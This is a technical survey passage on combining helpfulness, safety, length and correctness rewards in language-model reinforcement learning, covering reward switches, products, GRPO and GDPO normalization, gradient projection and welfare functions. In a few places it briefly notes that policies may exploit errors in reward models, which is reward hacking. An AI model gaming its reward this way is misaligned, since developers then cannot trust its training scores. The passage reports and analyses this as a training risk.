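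### Switching between reward models

A piecewise switch decides for each response which reward to use. The best-known example is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness:

R = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
R = helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta trained two reward models because a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones as well as good answers from bad. It converted the combined score to log odds and standardized it to make training more stable and keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

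On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged by the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but the threshold missed 45% of the unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55). If a missed response was to an unmarked prompt, training would reward it for its helpfulness alone.

In the drain-cleaner example, the winner depends on whether the prompt is marked. If it is, only safety counts and the refusal D wins. If not, A fails the threshold, the others receive their helpfulness scores, and B wins. The careful answer C wins in neither case. The threshold can also produce odd rankings on unmarked prompts. A response that fails it with a safety score of 0.14 keeps 0.14 as its reward, which beats a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

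Researchers kept using separate reward models after Llama 2. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a large one for helpfulness and a smaller one for safety, both built from Llama 3 models. Researchers also kept using rules that switch the reward by prompt type, and Loye and colleagues tested one as a baseline for their agents. On harmless prompts, it gives full reward for finishing with any tool call. On sensitive prompts, it also requires that the tools be safe, and on harmful ones it requires a refusal without tool calls. An agent given a harmless prompt therefore earns as much for calling an irrelevant tool as for completing the task.

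With Qwen3-8B, the switch reduced the average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 24.2%, while the weighted rubric reduced it to 15.9% with slightly lower tool-use accuracy (79.5% against 80.8%). With Qwen3-14B the scores were closer, at 26.4% for the switch and 24.8% for the rubric. With a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training on the switch failed under three random seeds, and the model produced repetitive text or no tool calls. But the rubric contains far more detailed information than the switch's yes-or-no checks, so these results do not show that switching itself caused the worse results.

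### Products and safe-completion training

Multiplying two scores also limits how far one can make up for the other, but it doesn't use a threshold. OpenAI used this rule in *safe-completion training*, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. To show the problem with this approach, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compare two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious.

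Safe-completion training judges the response instead. One reward model gives a safety score s from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance, with values between them for minor violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s

A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. In the drain-cleaner example, A and D both score zero, so without credit for indirect helpfulness, training would not favor D's useless refusal over A's dangerous answer. If D instead offered advice on commercial drain cleaners and earned a helpfulness of 0.3, its product would be 0.3, higher than B's.

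In a product, the value of improving one score depends on the other. Raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the product for B, whose helpfulness is 0.8, but only 0.04 for E. Multiplying all safety scores by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the product avoids one of the weighted sum's scale problems. Adding a constant can change the ranking. Raising every safety score by 1 puts B ahead of C, with products of 1.04 and 1.02. The scores therefore need a meaningful zero, which raw rewards learned from comparisons lack. Products also penalize small shortfalls heavily when there are many criteria, since five scores of 0.8 multiply to about 0.33.

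A developer can still weight a product by raising the scores to different powers. With h³·s, B scores 0.154 and C scores 0.151, so B wins. No weighted sum of the original scores can make B win.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that had the same architecture, pretraining data and other training. Each model generated four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Two thirds of the prompts were about illicit activities. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4.

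The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses scored slightly higher for helpfulness on average on harmless and dual-use prompts, and more than 1 point higher on malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities, although its unsafe responses were generally less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the refusal model and scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness.

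Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the safe-completion model with the refusal model on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. Reviewers found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest.

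These results support the whole training method more than the product itself, because the supervised stage also changed and Yuan and colleagues did not compare the product with a sum or a gate. The new supervised stage taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited safe answer and a refusal with alternatives. Part of the automated gain in helpfulness also reflects the rating scale, which gives a plain refusal 1 point and safety education 2, since safe-completion training explicitly rewards safety education. The human comparison is better evidence of a gain in helpfulness because reviewers used their own judgement. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 showed larger safety gains on malicious and dual-use prompts, but those models differ in many other ways.

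In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a product with a sum, using a 3-billion-parameter model. They gave each response one score for the user's benefit and one for the model's side, which included answer quality, length and correct use of a reasoning format. They trained one version on the square root of the two scores' product and another on their equally weighted sum. The product version scored higher on their "social welfare" measure for all four datasets, but that measure is the same formula it was trained on.

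Their dominance counts are more informative because they do not depend on how the two scores are combined. On mathematics questions, the product version's answer dominated the sum version's in 106 cases, the sum version's dominated in 35, and neither dominated in 196. On safety questions, the counts were 220, 7 and 71. So the product version often did better on both scores, although both scores include answer quality and can rise together. Zhu and colleagues also asked people to rate the model's answers, but did not include the sum version in that test.

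### Average product and product of averages

The half-and-half mixture of A and D averages 0.5 on both rewards, so its product of averages is 0.25. But each response has a product of zero, so the average product is zero. In general,

E[h · s] = E[h] · E[s] + Cov(h, s)

where the covariance is positive if helpful responses tend to be the safe ones and negative if they tend to be the unsafe ones. In this mixture it is −0.25. The average product therefore rewards a model for being helpful and safe in the same response, while the product of averages also gives credit for being helpful in some responses and safe in others.

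Both rules choose C when all five responses are available, but they differ if the model cannot produce C. The average product is then highest when the model always answers B, at 0.24. The product of averages is highest when it answers B five times out of seven and refuses otherwise, at about 0.286. On average, the second policy is less helpful than the first (0.57 against 0.80) but safer (0.50 against 0.30).

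Scoring each response makes more sense when a user asks about dangerous chemicals, because refusing someone else does not offset the harm from a dangerous answer. Averages are more appropriate when people care about a total, such as the benefit each rater group receives over many conversations. Using them requires constraints or welfare functions on the whole policy.

### Flattening high rewards

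The cap in the opening table limits the helpfulness score to 0.6. A, B and C then have the same helpfulness score, so C beats the other two for any positive weight on safety. Without the cap, A wins once the helpfulness weight exceeds 7/11. The disadvantage of the cap is that an excellent answer earns no more reward for helpfulness than a good one.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, flatten rewards more gradually. They call a response good on one property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For a reward r learned from comparisons, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They use its logarithm as the new reward:

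u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The reward u is log p(good) because the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/β). With β = 1, exp(u/β) equals p(good), so the policy samples responses as if it had drawn them from the reference policy and kept only the good ones.

The transform greatly shrinks the advantage that training gives one good response over another. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training favours the second by an extra factor of about 10 under the original rewards and about 1.01 under the transformed rewards. This reduces the incentive to exploit small errors at the top of the reward model's range.

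Adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of a product of probabilities. If judgements of different properties are independent for a given response, this product is the probability that the response is good on all of them. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties with one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The original rewards have the same sum for both responses, but the probabilities multiply to 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response.

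The result depends on the reference. If it is too low, most responses already exceed it and the reward flattens before the model has improved. If it is too high, the transform is almost linear and changes little. Lowering the reference for one property shifts training towards the other, much as lowering its weight would. To combine helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues set both references at the median score of the starting model's responses when picking the best of several samples, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. In a test on helpfulness alone, a constant reference of zero for all prompts performed worse than the original reward.

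In experiments, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum tested. It did so even when the policy stayed close to its starting point, where reward hacking is rare, so the advantage probably came partly from favouring balanced responses. But a response counted as successful only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is close to what the transformed reward is designed to encourage. A developer willing to accept slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might judge the methods differently.

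*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a related problem in some current rubric methods, which replace a judge's yes or no with the probability of yes to get finer scores. Confident judges give probabilities near 0 or 1, so the reward becomes almost binary. Changing the criterion's weight rescales this reward but does not restore the lost distinctions.

### Combinations in recent model reports

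Developers now often use several of these rules together. For training on human preferences, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adjusts rewards for length and adds a conciseness bonus gated on quality, so a response can't earn the bonus merely by being short. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead varies the strength of a length penalty. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by a power of the share of attempts that solve the problem, so long reasoning is penalized less on hard problems. For incorrect answers, the penalty's strength is fixed.

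Developers can also train safety into a reward model before any formula combines the rewards. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained one reward model on general human preferences and synthetic safety data. The model reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them. With a single reward model, the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the training examples, so a developer who wants a different balance may have to change the data and retrain the model.

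A model can also be trained on different rewards at different times. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all its tasks together was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the staged training used previously, which often damaged some abilities. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps most tasks together but trains separately on software engineering, because those tasks take much longer to generate, and then on human preferences. No weight balances the rewards of separate stages, so how much of the earlier training survives depends on how long the later stages run and how far they move the model.

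## Combining rewards inside the training update

An aggregation rule such as a weighted sum gives each response a score. Training compares this score with those of other responses to the same prompt, rescales the difference, and uses the result to update the model's parameters. Developers can combine the rewards before or after the rescaling, or they can combine the parameter updates computed from each reward. These choices can lead to different policies even with the same rewards and weights.

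### Group-relative policy optimization

Many developers now use *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward a response will earn and measures the response against that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second network, because it measures responses against one another. For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them into a total R for each response and compute

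A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The number A is the response's *advantage*. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one, making larger changes when the advantage is further from zero. A clipping rule limits how much one round of updates can change the probabilities, and developers can add the KL penalty as a separate term.

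Dividing by the standard deviation loses information. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, each is 0.5 from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Totals of 1 and 2 also give −0.707 and 0.707. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that earns both rewards should get a stronger push than one that earns only one.

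### Normalizing each reward first

Their alternative, GDPO, which NVIDIA published in January 2026, first computes a separate advantage for each reward, using that reward's group mean and standard deviation. It then adds these advantages, multiplied by weights if the rewards differ in importance. Finally, it normalizes the sums over all prompts in the batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this last step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.707 and 0.707, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.414 and 1.414.

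Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without the batch step, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to molecular design, also found it important for stability. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that the step has a side effect even with a single reward. If rewards vary within the group for only M of the B prompts in a batch, the batch step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), so they double when a quarter of the prompts have varying rewards.

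GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction either. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each have a total reward of 1. Two earn only the first reward, and one earns only the second. They state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. That is true for each reward separately, but the first reward's advantages are 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155, and the second's are the negatives of these, so they add up to zero when the rewards have equal weights.

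The benefit is clearer when rewards have different scales. The earlier example of a safety grader with compressed scores (0.4 + 0.2s instead of s) made the full answer A win an equally weighted sum. GDPO removes the compression, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same safety advantages for both sets of scores:

| Response | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage | GDPO, before batch step | GRPO, compressed safety |
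|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1.14 | −1.25 | −0.11 | 1.08 |
| B, detailed answer | 0.62 | −0.47 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| C, careful answer | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| D, refusal | −1.46 | 1.36 | −0.10 | −1.43 |
| E, vague answer | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.62 | −0.55 |

### GDPO in experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. The tool-calling models had to choose the correct tool and follow an output format. The mathematics models had to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). The coding models had to pass test cases and stay within a length limit.

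| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Broke format or length rule, GRPO | Broke format or length rule, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
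| AIME mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| CodeContests coding, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 63.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Taco coding, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 45.1% | 48.4% | 11.8% | 10.8% |

GDPO did better in nearly every comparison in the table, although GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few of the other mathematics tests. When training included a third reward for code that runs without errors, code from the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO's code had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

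Some developers, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. This distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. In the tool-calling experiment, however, the smaller model trained this way produced the correct format 0% of the time and had an accuracy of 29.3%.

On AIME, a set of competition problems, every model was less accurate after training. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 55.4%, but 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit. In the training curves for the 1.5B model, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell.

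### Why a smaller weight may not help

To restore the accuracy, a developer might give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

They then gated the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and GDPO's from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model. The share of answers that were too long also rose, to 29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO. With the gate, lowering the length weight steadily increased this share, as a developer would expect.

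Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often optimizes the easier reward whatever its weight. One possible reason, based on the formulas, is that every sampled answer to a hard problem may be wrong. Only the length reward then varies within the group, and nothing opposes the push toward shorter answers. In GRPO, the length reward's weight then cancels out, because it multiplies both the numerator of the advantage and the standard deviation in the denominator. Gating the length reward on correctness removes the push, because every wrong answer then gets a length reward of zero.

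### How normalization changes the weights

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO behaves approximately like a weighted sum in which reward i has weight

wᵢ / σᵢ(x)

on prompt x, where σᵢ(x) is the reward's standard deviation within the group. A reward that barely varies on a prompt therefore gets a large weight there. Suppose two answers to a harmless question score 0.9 and 0.5 for helpfulness, and 0.97 and 0.99 for safety. GRPO favours the first answer, which has the higher total. GDPO turns both differences into advantages of 0.707 and −0.707 in opposite directions, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

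The problem is smaller for rewards of 0 or 1, because in groups of four responses their standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four rewards are the same. It matters more for learned reward models, which give continuous scores.

GRPO doesn't change the rewards' relative weights within a prompt, but its denominator affects how much each prompt counts. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that this denominator depends on the rewards' variances and on how they vary together, and that a reward with a large scale can dominate it. The paper's method changes only the denominator.

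Correlation between rewards also affects their influence. If the normalized rewards have correlations ρⱼₖ, the covariance of the combined advantage with reward k is

wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

where the sum covers the other rewards. With weights of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on format and a correlation of 0.6, the covariances are 1.3 and 1.1, so the two rewards are much closer in influence than their weights suggest. Olaleye and colleagues point out that this needs no correction if the weights apply to the raw rewards. Their method is for developers who want the weights to apply to the uncorrelated parts of the rewards.

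The correction can penalize a reward that training is meant to increase. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it gives the second reward a negative weight once the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with two almost identical rewards, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In tool calling with three rewards, the method achieved 3.8% more training reward than GDPO but slightly lower accuracy on new problems.

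### Dropping conflicting responses

When a response has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another, the two partly cancel in GDPO's sum. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a loss of useful signal and drops such responses from the update. It also scales down the update for prompts where it drops many responses.

In the drain-cleaner table, the strict filter drops A, B and D, so training favours C and discourages E. The same would happen if the developer gave helpfulness a weight of 0.9, even though A would then have the highest weighted sum of advantages. The filter therefore favours responses that are above average on both rewards, whatever weights the developer chooses.

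A softer filter takes the weights into account. It keeps a response if

|Σ wᵢAᵢ| / Σ |wᵢAᵢ|

exceeds a threshold. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio is 0.78 for A. The study used thresholds of 0.5, which would keep A, and 0.8, which would drop it.

In tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B and two rewards, the strict filter raised accuracy from GDPO's 61.6% to 62.9%, but the standard deviations over five runs were between 1.5 and 2 points. In helpfulness and safety training with Qwen2.5-7B, the average of the two scores was 5.70 with the filter, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.43 with GRPO.

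*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of the discarded information by comparing responses in pairs and using the pairs on which the rewards agree. In a representative run, its correctness reward late in training averaged 1.63, compared with 1.42 for plain GRPO and 1.40 for GD²PO, which relies on filtering alone.

### Combining gradients

Developers can also keep the rewards separate until they have computed a gradient for each one. The gradient gᵢ of reward i points in the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that reward's average fastest. A small step in direction d changes the average in proportion to the dot product gᵢ · d. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other reward's average.

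Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient h = (3, 0) and a safety gradient s = (−1, 1). The dot product of the gradients is −3, and their sum is (2, 1). Since s · (2, 1) = −1, a small step in the direction of the sum makes the model less safe.

*Gradient projection*, which dates from 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

h′ = h − (h · s / |s|²) s = (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

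s′ = s − (h · s / |h|²) h = (−1, 1) + ⅓ × (3, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (1.5, 2.5), which raises both rewards. If one reward has priority, the developer can leave its gradient unchanged and project only the other.

*Multiple-gradient descent*, introduced by Désidéri in 2012, looks for a direction that improves every objective. It takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If that vector isn't zero, a small enough step along it raises every reward. With two gradients, h and s, that both have positive weight, the shortest vector d is perpendicular to h − s, so h · d = s · d and both rewards rise at the same rate.

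Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), point out two drawbacks for language models. Improving all rewards at the same rate holds back a reward that still has much to gain when another is close to its maximum. The smallest gradient also has the most influence on the direction, although it may belong to a reward on which the model already scores well. They therefore divide each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding the shortest vector. Dividing by the length makes each reward improve in proportion to the length of its original gradient.

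The table compares the methods on the two short vectors. The steps differ in length, so the balance between the values in the last two columns matters more than their size.

| Method | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| Projection of both | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 |
| Projection, helpfulness first | (3, 1) | 9 | −2 |
| Projection, safety first | (0.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
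| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one test set, plain multiple-gradient descent scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92. They used gradients from only the last layer to save memory, so the guarantee of joint improvement doesn't strictly cover the whole network. A second version, P-GAPO, sums the unit-length gradients using weights chosen by the user. It mostly outperformed ordinary weighted sums of rewards when the weights were fairly even, but did slightly worse when one objective had 80% of the weight.

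### Balancing gradients that agree

Projection doesn't change gradients that don't conflict, even if one is much longer and dominates the sum. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) also adjusts these compatible gradients. It replaces each gradient's length with its square root to get a second direction, then mixes that direction with the plain sum. The second direction's share grows as the gradients align more closely, up to 25%. The result has the same length as the plain sum.

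The adjustment is usually modest. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the ratio of their contributions changes from 9:1 to about 7.4:1.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and averaged the results over three test sets and three training runs. ORPG scored 5.589 for helpfulness and 6.904 for harmlessness. The best competing scores were GDPO's 5.174 for helpfulness and GD²PO's 6.458 for harmlessness, so ORPG beat every other trained model on both averages. However, the same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, and this experiment had no KL penalty, so some of the gain could come from exploiting errors in the reward models.

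Balancing compatible gradients accounted for most of the improvement over simply adding them. Without balancing, helpfulness fell to 5.212 and harmlessness to 6.710. Without the projection of conflicting gradients, the scores were 5.563 and 6.859. Gradients rarely conflicted, so ORPG projected them in only 6.5% of updates on average. In the version that used projection alone, they never conflicted, so that version in effect just added them.

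In mathematics, Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority over length and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO | 60.3% | 1,456 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG dominated the untrained model, but its answers were longer than those of the other trained models, so it did not dominate them. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it was less accurate than GRPO (47.0% against 51.1%). A developer with limited compute could reasonably prefer one of the other methods.

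The plain sum of separate gradients was almost as accurate as ORPG, so most of the accuracy gain over GRPO and GDPO must come from something other than how ORPG combines the gradients. A likely source is that ORPG and the plain sum both compared lengths only among correct answers, while the other methods also rewarded short wrong answers. This restriction works much like the gate in the GDPO experiments.

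### Protecting a main objective

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, protect the main objective without computing separate gradients. Their method, PAPO, from October 2026, combines a main advantage M with a secondary advantage S. If the two have the same sign, it uses M + αS, where α is the secondary weight. If they have opposite signs, it uses

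M · (1 − tanh(α|S| / |M|))

Tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so a strong conflict can shrink the main advantage almost to zero but can't reverse it. Suppose a wrong but short answer has M = −0.5 and S = 1.5, and α = 0.5. A weighted sum gives 0.25, so training would favour the wrong answer, whereas PAPO gives about −0.05. A final normalization within the group can still change an advantage's sign, but it can't move a response with a negative main advantage above one with a positive main advantage.

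Unlike a gate, PAPO still distinguishes between short and long wrong answers. This becomes a weakness when every answer in the group is wrong, because all the main advantages are then zero and length alone determines the update. The final normalization also cancels α, just as normalization cancels the weight in GRPO.

Even so, Qwen3-8B trained with PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 51.0% with GRPO and 50.9% with GDPO. It also kept 87.6% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 81.2% with GRPO and 77.6% with GDPO. Some of the tests are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so PAPO's 23-point lead over GRPO there amounts to seven problems. In a tool-use test, PAPO was more accurate than GDPO (89.9% against 86.9%) but made more tool calls per query (0.33 against 0.25), so neither dominated the other.

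### Where training stops

Multiple-gradient descent stops at a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no small change to the parameters improves every reward at once. Every policy on the frontier is Pareto-stationary, so the method provides no criterion for choosing among them, and the outcome depends heavily on where training starts.

In the drain-cleaner example, a policy that gives all five responses equally often has average scores of (0.56, 0.48). If training improved both rewards at the same rate until the policy reached the frontier, the policy would end near (0.67, 0.59). A more cautious model that refuses 60% of the time and otherwise gives the vague answer E would start at (0.16, 0.76) and end near (0.27, 0.87). The developer has specified no preference between these results, so the difference comes entirely from the starting model.

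Training can also stop before it reaches the Pareto frontier. A model that always answers E never samples C, so the gradients of both rewards are zero even though C dominates E.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, also warn that multiple-gradient descent can ignore the user's intended trade-off. They start from the weighted sum of the gradients and add a limited correction toward the objectives that would benefit least. They also cap each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave it. Under standard smoothness assumptions, they prove that training can settle only at points where the weighted sum of the gradients is zero, so the user's weights still influence the outcome.

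Other methods change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two. The first keeps the user's weights but multiplies every reward by a common factor. This factor is larger when the latest version of the model increases the hypervolume, which is the volume of reward space dominated by the versions found so far. Standard GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the common factor. If the training code did this, the gains reported for GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, are probably due to chance.

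The second method starts with equal weights and raises the weight of objectives whose gradients are large or point the same way as the others. When Qwen3-8B was trained this way to write accurate, concise and clear mathematical solutions, the weight on conciseness soon fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of that weight moved to accuracy. Models trained with GRPO averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per solution, compared with 83.0% and 861 tokens under equal fixed weights. With RLOO, another training algorithm, accuracy was 82.0% under both schemes, and the dynamic weights again gave shorter solutions.

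This method sets the final weights from the gradients, so nobody has to specify how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer. The gains were limited for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

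## Welfare functions and constraints on average rewards

A *welfare function* lets the developer decide explicitly how much of one reward to give up for another. It takes a policy's average reward vector, V = (V₁, …, Vₙ), and returns a single number that measures how well the policy serves all the objectives or groups together. The developer then looks for the policy that maximizes this number.

### From the average to the worst-off reward

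Many common welfare functions belong to one family, the *p-means*:

W_p(V) = ((V₁ᵖ + … + Vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The formula assumes the average rewards are positive. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which ranks policies as an equally weighted sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of their average rewards. Economists call this *Nash welfare*. As p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest average reward, which gives the *worst-off rule*.

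The exponent p determines how much a gain in one reward counts relative to an equal gain in another, because a small gain in reward i adds to W_p in proportion to Vᵢᵖ⁻¹. Suppose helpfulness averages 0.2 and safety 0.8. A small gain in helpfulness then increases welfare as much as an equal gain in safety at p = 1, four times as much under Nash welfare, and 16 times as much at p = −1. Under the worst-off rule, a small gain in safety doesn't increase welfare at all, because helpfulness has the lower average.

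Exponents above 1 favour lopsided policies. In the drain-cleaner example, A and D each score 0.71 at p = 2, and C scores 0.65. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that p must be at most 1 to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving resources from someone better off to someone worse off should raise welfare. At p = 1, such a transfer leaves welfare unchanged.

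Average welfare and Nash welfare both select C. The worst-off rule selects a mixture of 10/11 C and 1/11 A, which gives 7/11 (about 0.636) on both rewards, while C alone scores only 0.6 on helpfulness. C stays optimal until p drops below about −2.6, because C is a corner of the frontier and a corner is optimal over a range of exchange rates. A developer who can't settle on p may therefore need only a small portfolio of policies to cover many values.

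Zhu and colleagues justify their square-root formula for Nash welfare by requiring that welfare rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, and that it be zero whenever either side has nothing. These requirements conflict when one side gains while the other stays at zero, and the formula then gives zero. For example, a policy that always refuses with D has zero welfare, and making its refusals even safer would not change that.

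The *generalized Gini welfare function* sorts the average rewards from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum that gives the lowest reward the largest weight. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the sorting makes the function impartial, since swapping rewards between objectives or users doesn't change the result. In the example, a weight below 7/11 on the lower reward selects C, and a higher weight selects the same mixture as the worst-off rule. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such functions must score average returns, because maximizing the average of each episode's welfare does not guarantee fair treatment across objectives.

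### Priorities, targets and floors

A *lexicographic* rule ranks policies by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. With safety first, it selects the refusal D, because no gain in helpfulness can offset a loss of safety. Learned rewards are rarely exactly equal, so the second reward seldom matters. *SPA* (2025), which puts harmlessness before helpfulness, considers it infeasible to optimize a language model fully for one and then the other. It approximates the order by training the model on preference pairs that reflect this priority. Another way to relax the rule is to accept any policy whose safety is within 0.3 of the maximum, which selects C.

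A target rule minimizes the distance between V and a target point or set. It does not favor further improvement once a policy has reached the target. If the target is at least 0.5 on both rewards, the rule ranks an equal mixture of C and E, at (0.5, 0.55), the same as C, even though C dominates the mixture.

Developers can also maximize one reward while setting floors on the others. With a floor of 0.5 on average safety, the most helpful policy answers with C five times out of seven and with the fully unsafe A the other 28.6% of the time. It averages 0.71 on helpfulness and 0.50 on safety. A floor of 0.5 on the safety of each response excludes A, B and E, so the most helpful policy always answers with C. A floor on the average over many prompts can be weaker still. If 90% of prompts are harmless and every answer to them has a safety of 1, the model meets an average floor of 0.9 even if it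 answers every dangerous prompt with A.

Raising the floor on the average reward by 0.1 lowers helpfulness by 0.057 while the floor is below 0.7, because C replaces A. Above 0.7, D replaces C and the same increase lowers helpfulness by 0.2. A developer who sets floors without looking at the frontier may not notice this jump in the loss.

### Changing a reward's scale or zero

Multiplying every safety score by three, or adding 1 to each, does not affect how the responses compare on safety, but either change can affect which policy a rule selects. The table gives each result in the original units.

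| Rule | Original scores | Safety × 3 | Safety + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | C, (0.60, 0.70) | D, (0, 1) | C, (0.60, 0.70) |
| Nash welfare | C, (0.60, 0.70) | C, (0.60, 0.70) | 54% C and 46% A, (0.79, 0.38) |
| Worst-off rule | 91% C and 9% A, (0.64, 0.64) | 40% C and 60% A, (0.84, 0.28) | A, (1, 0) |

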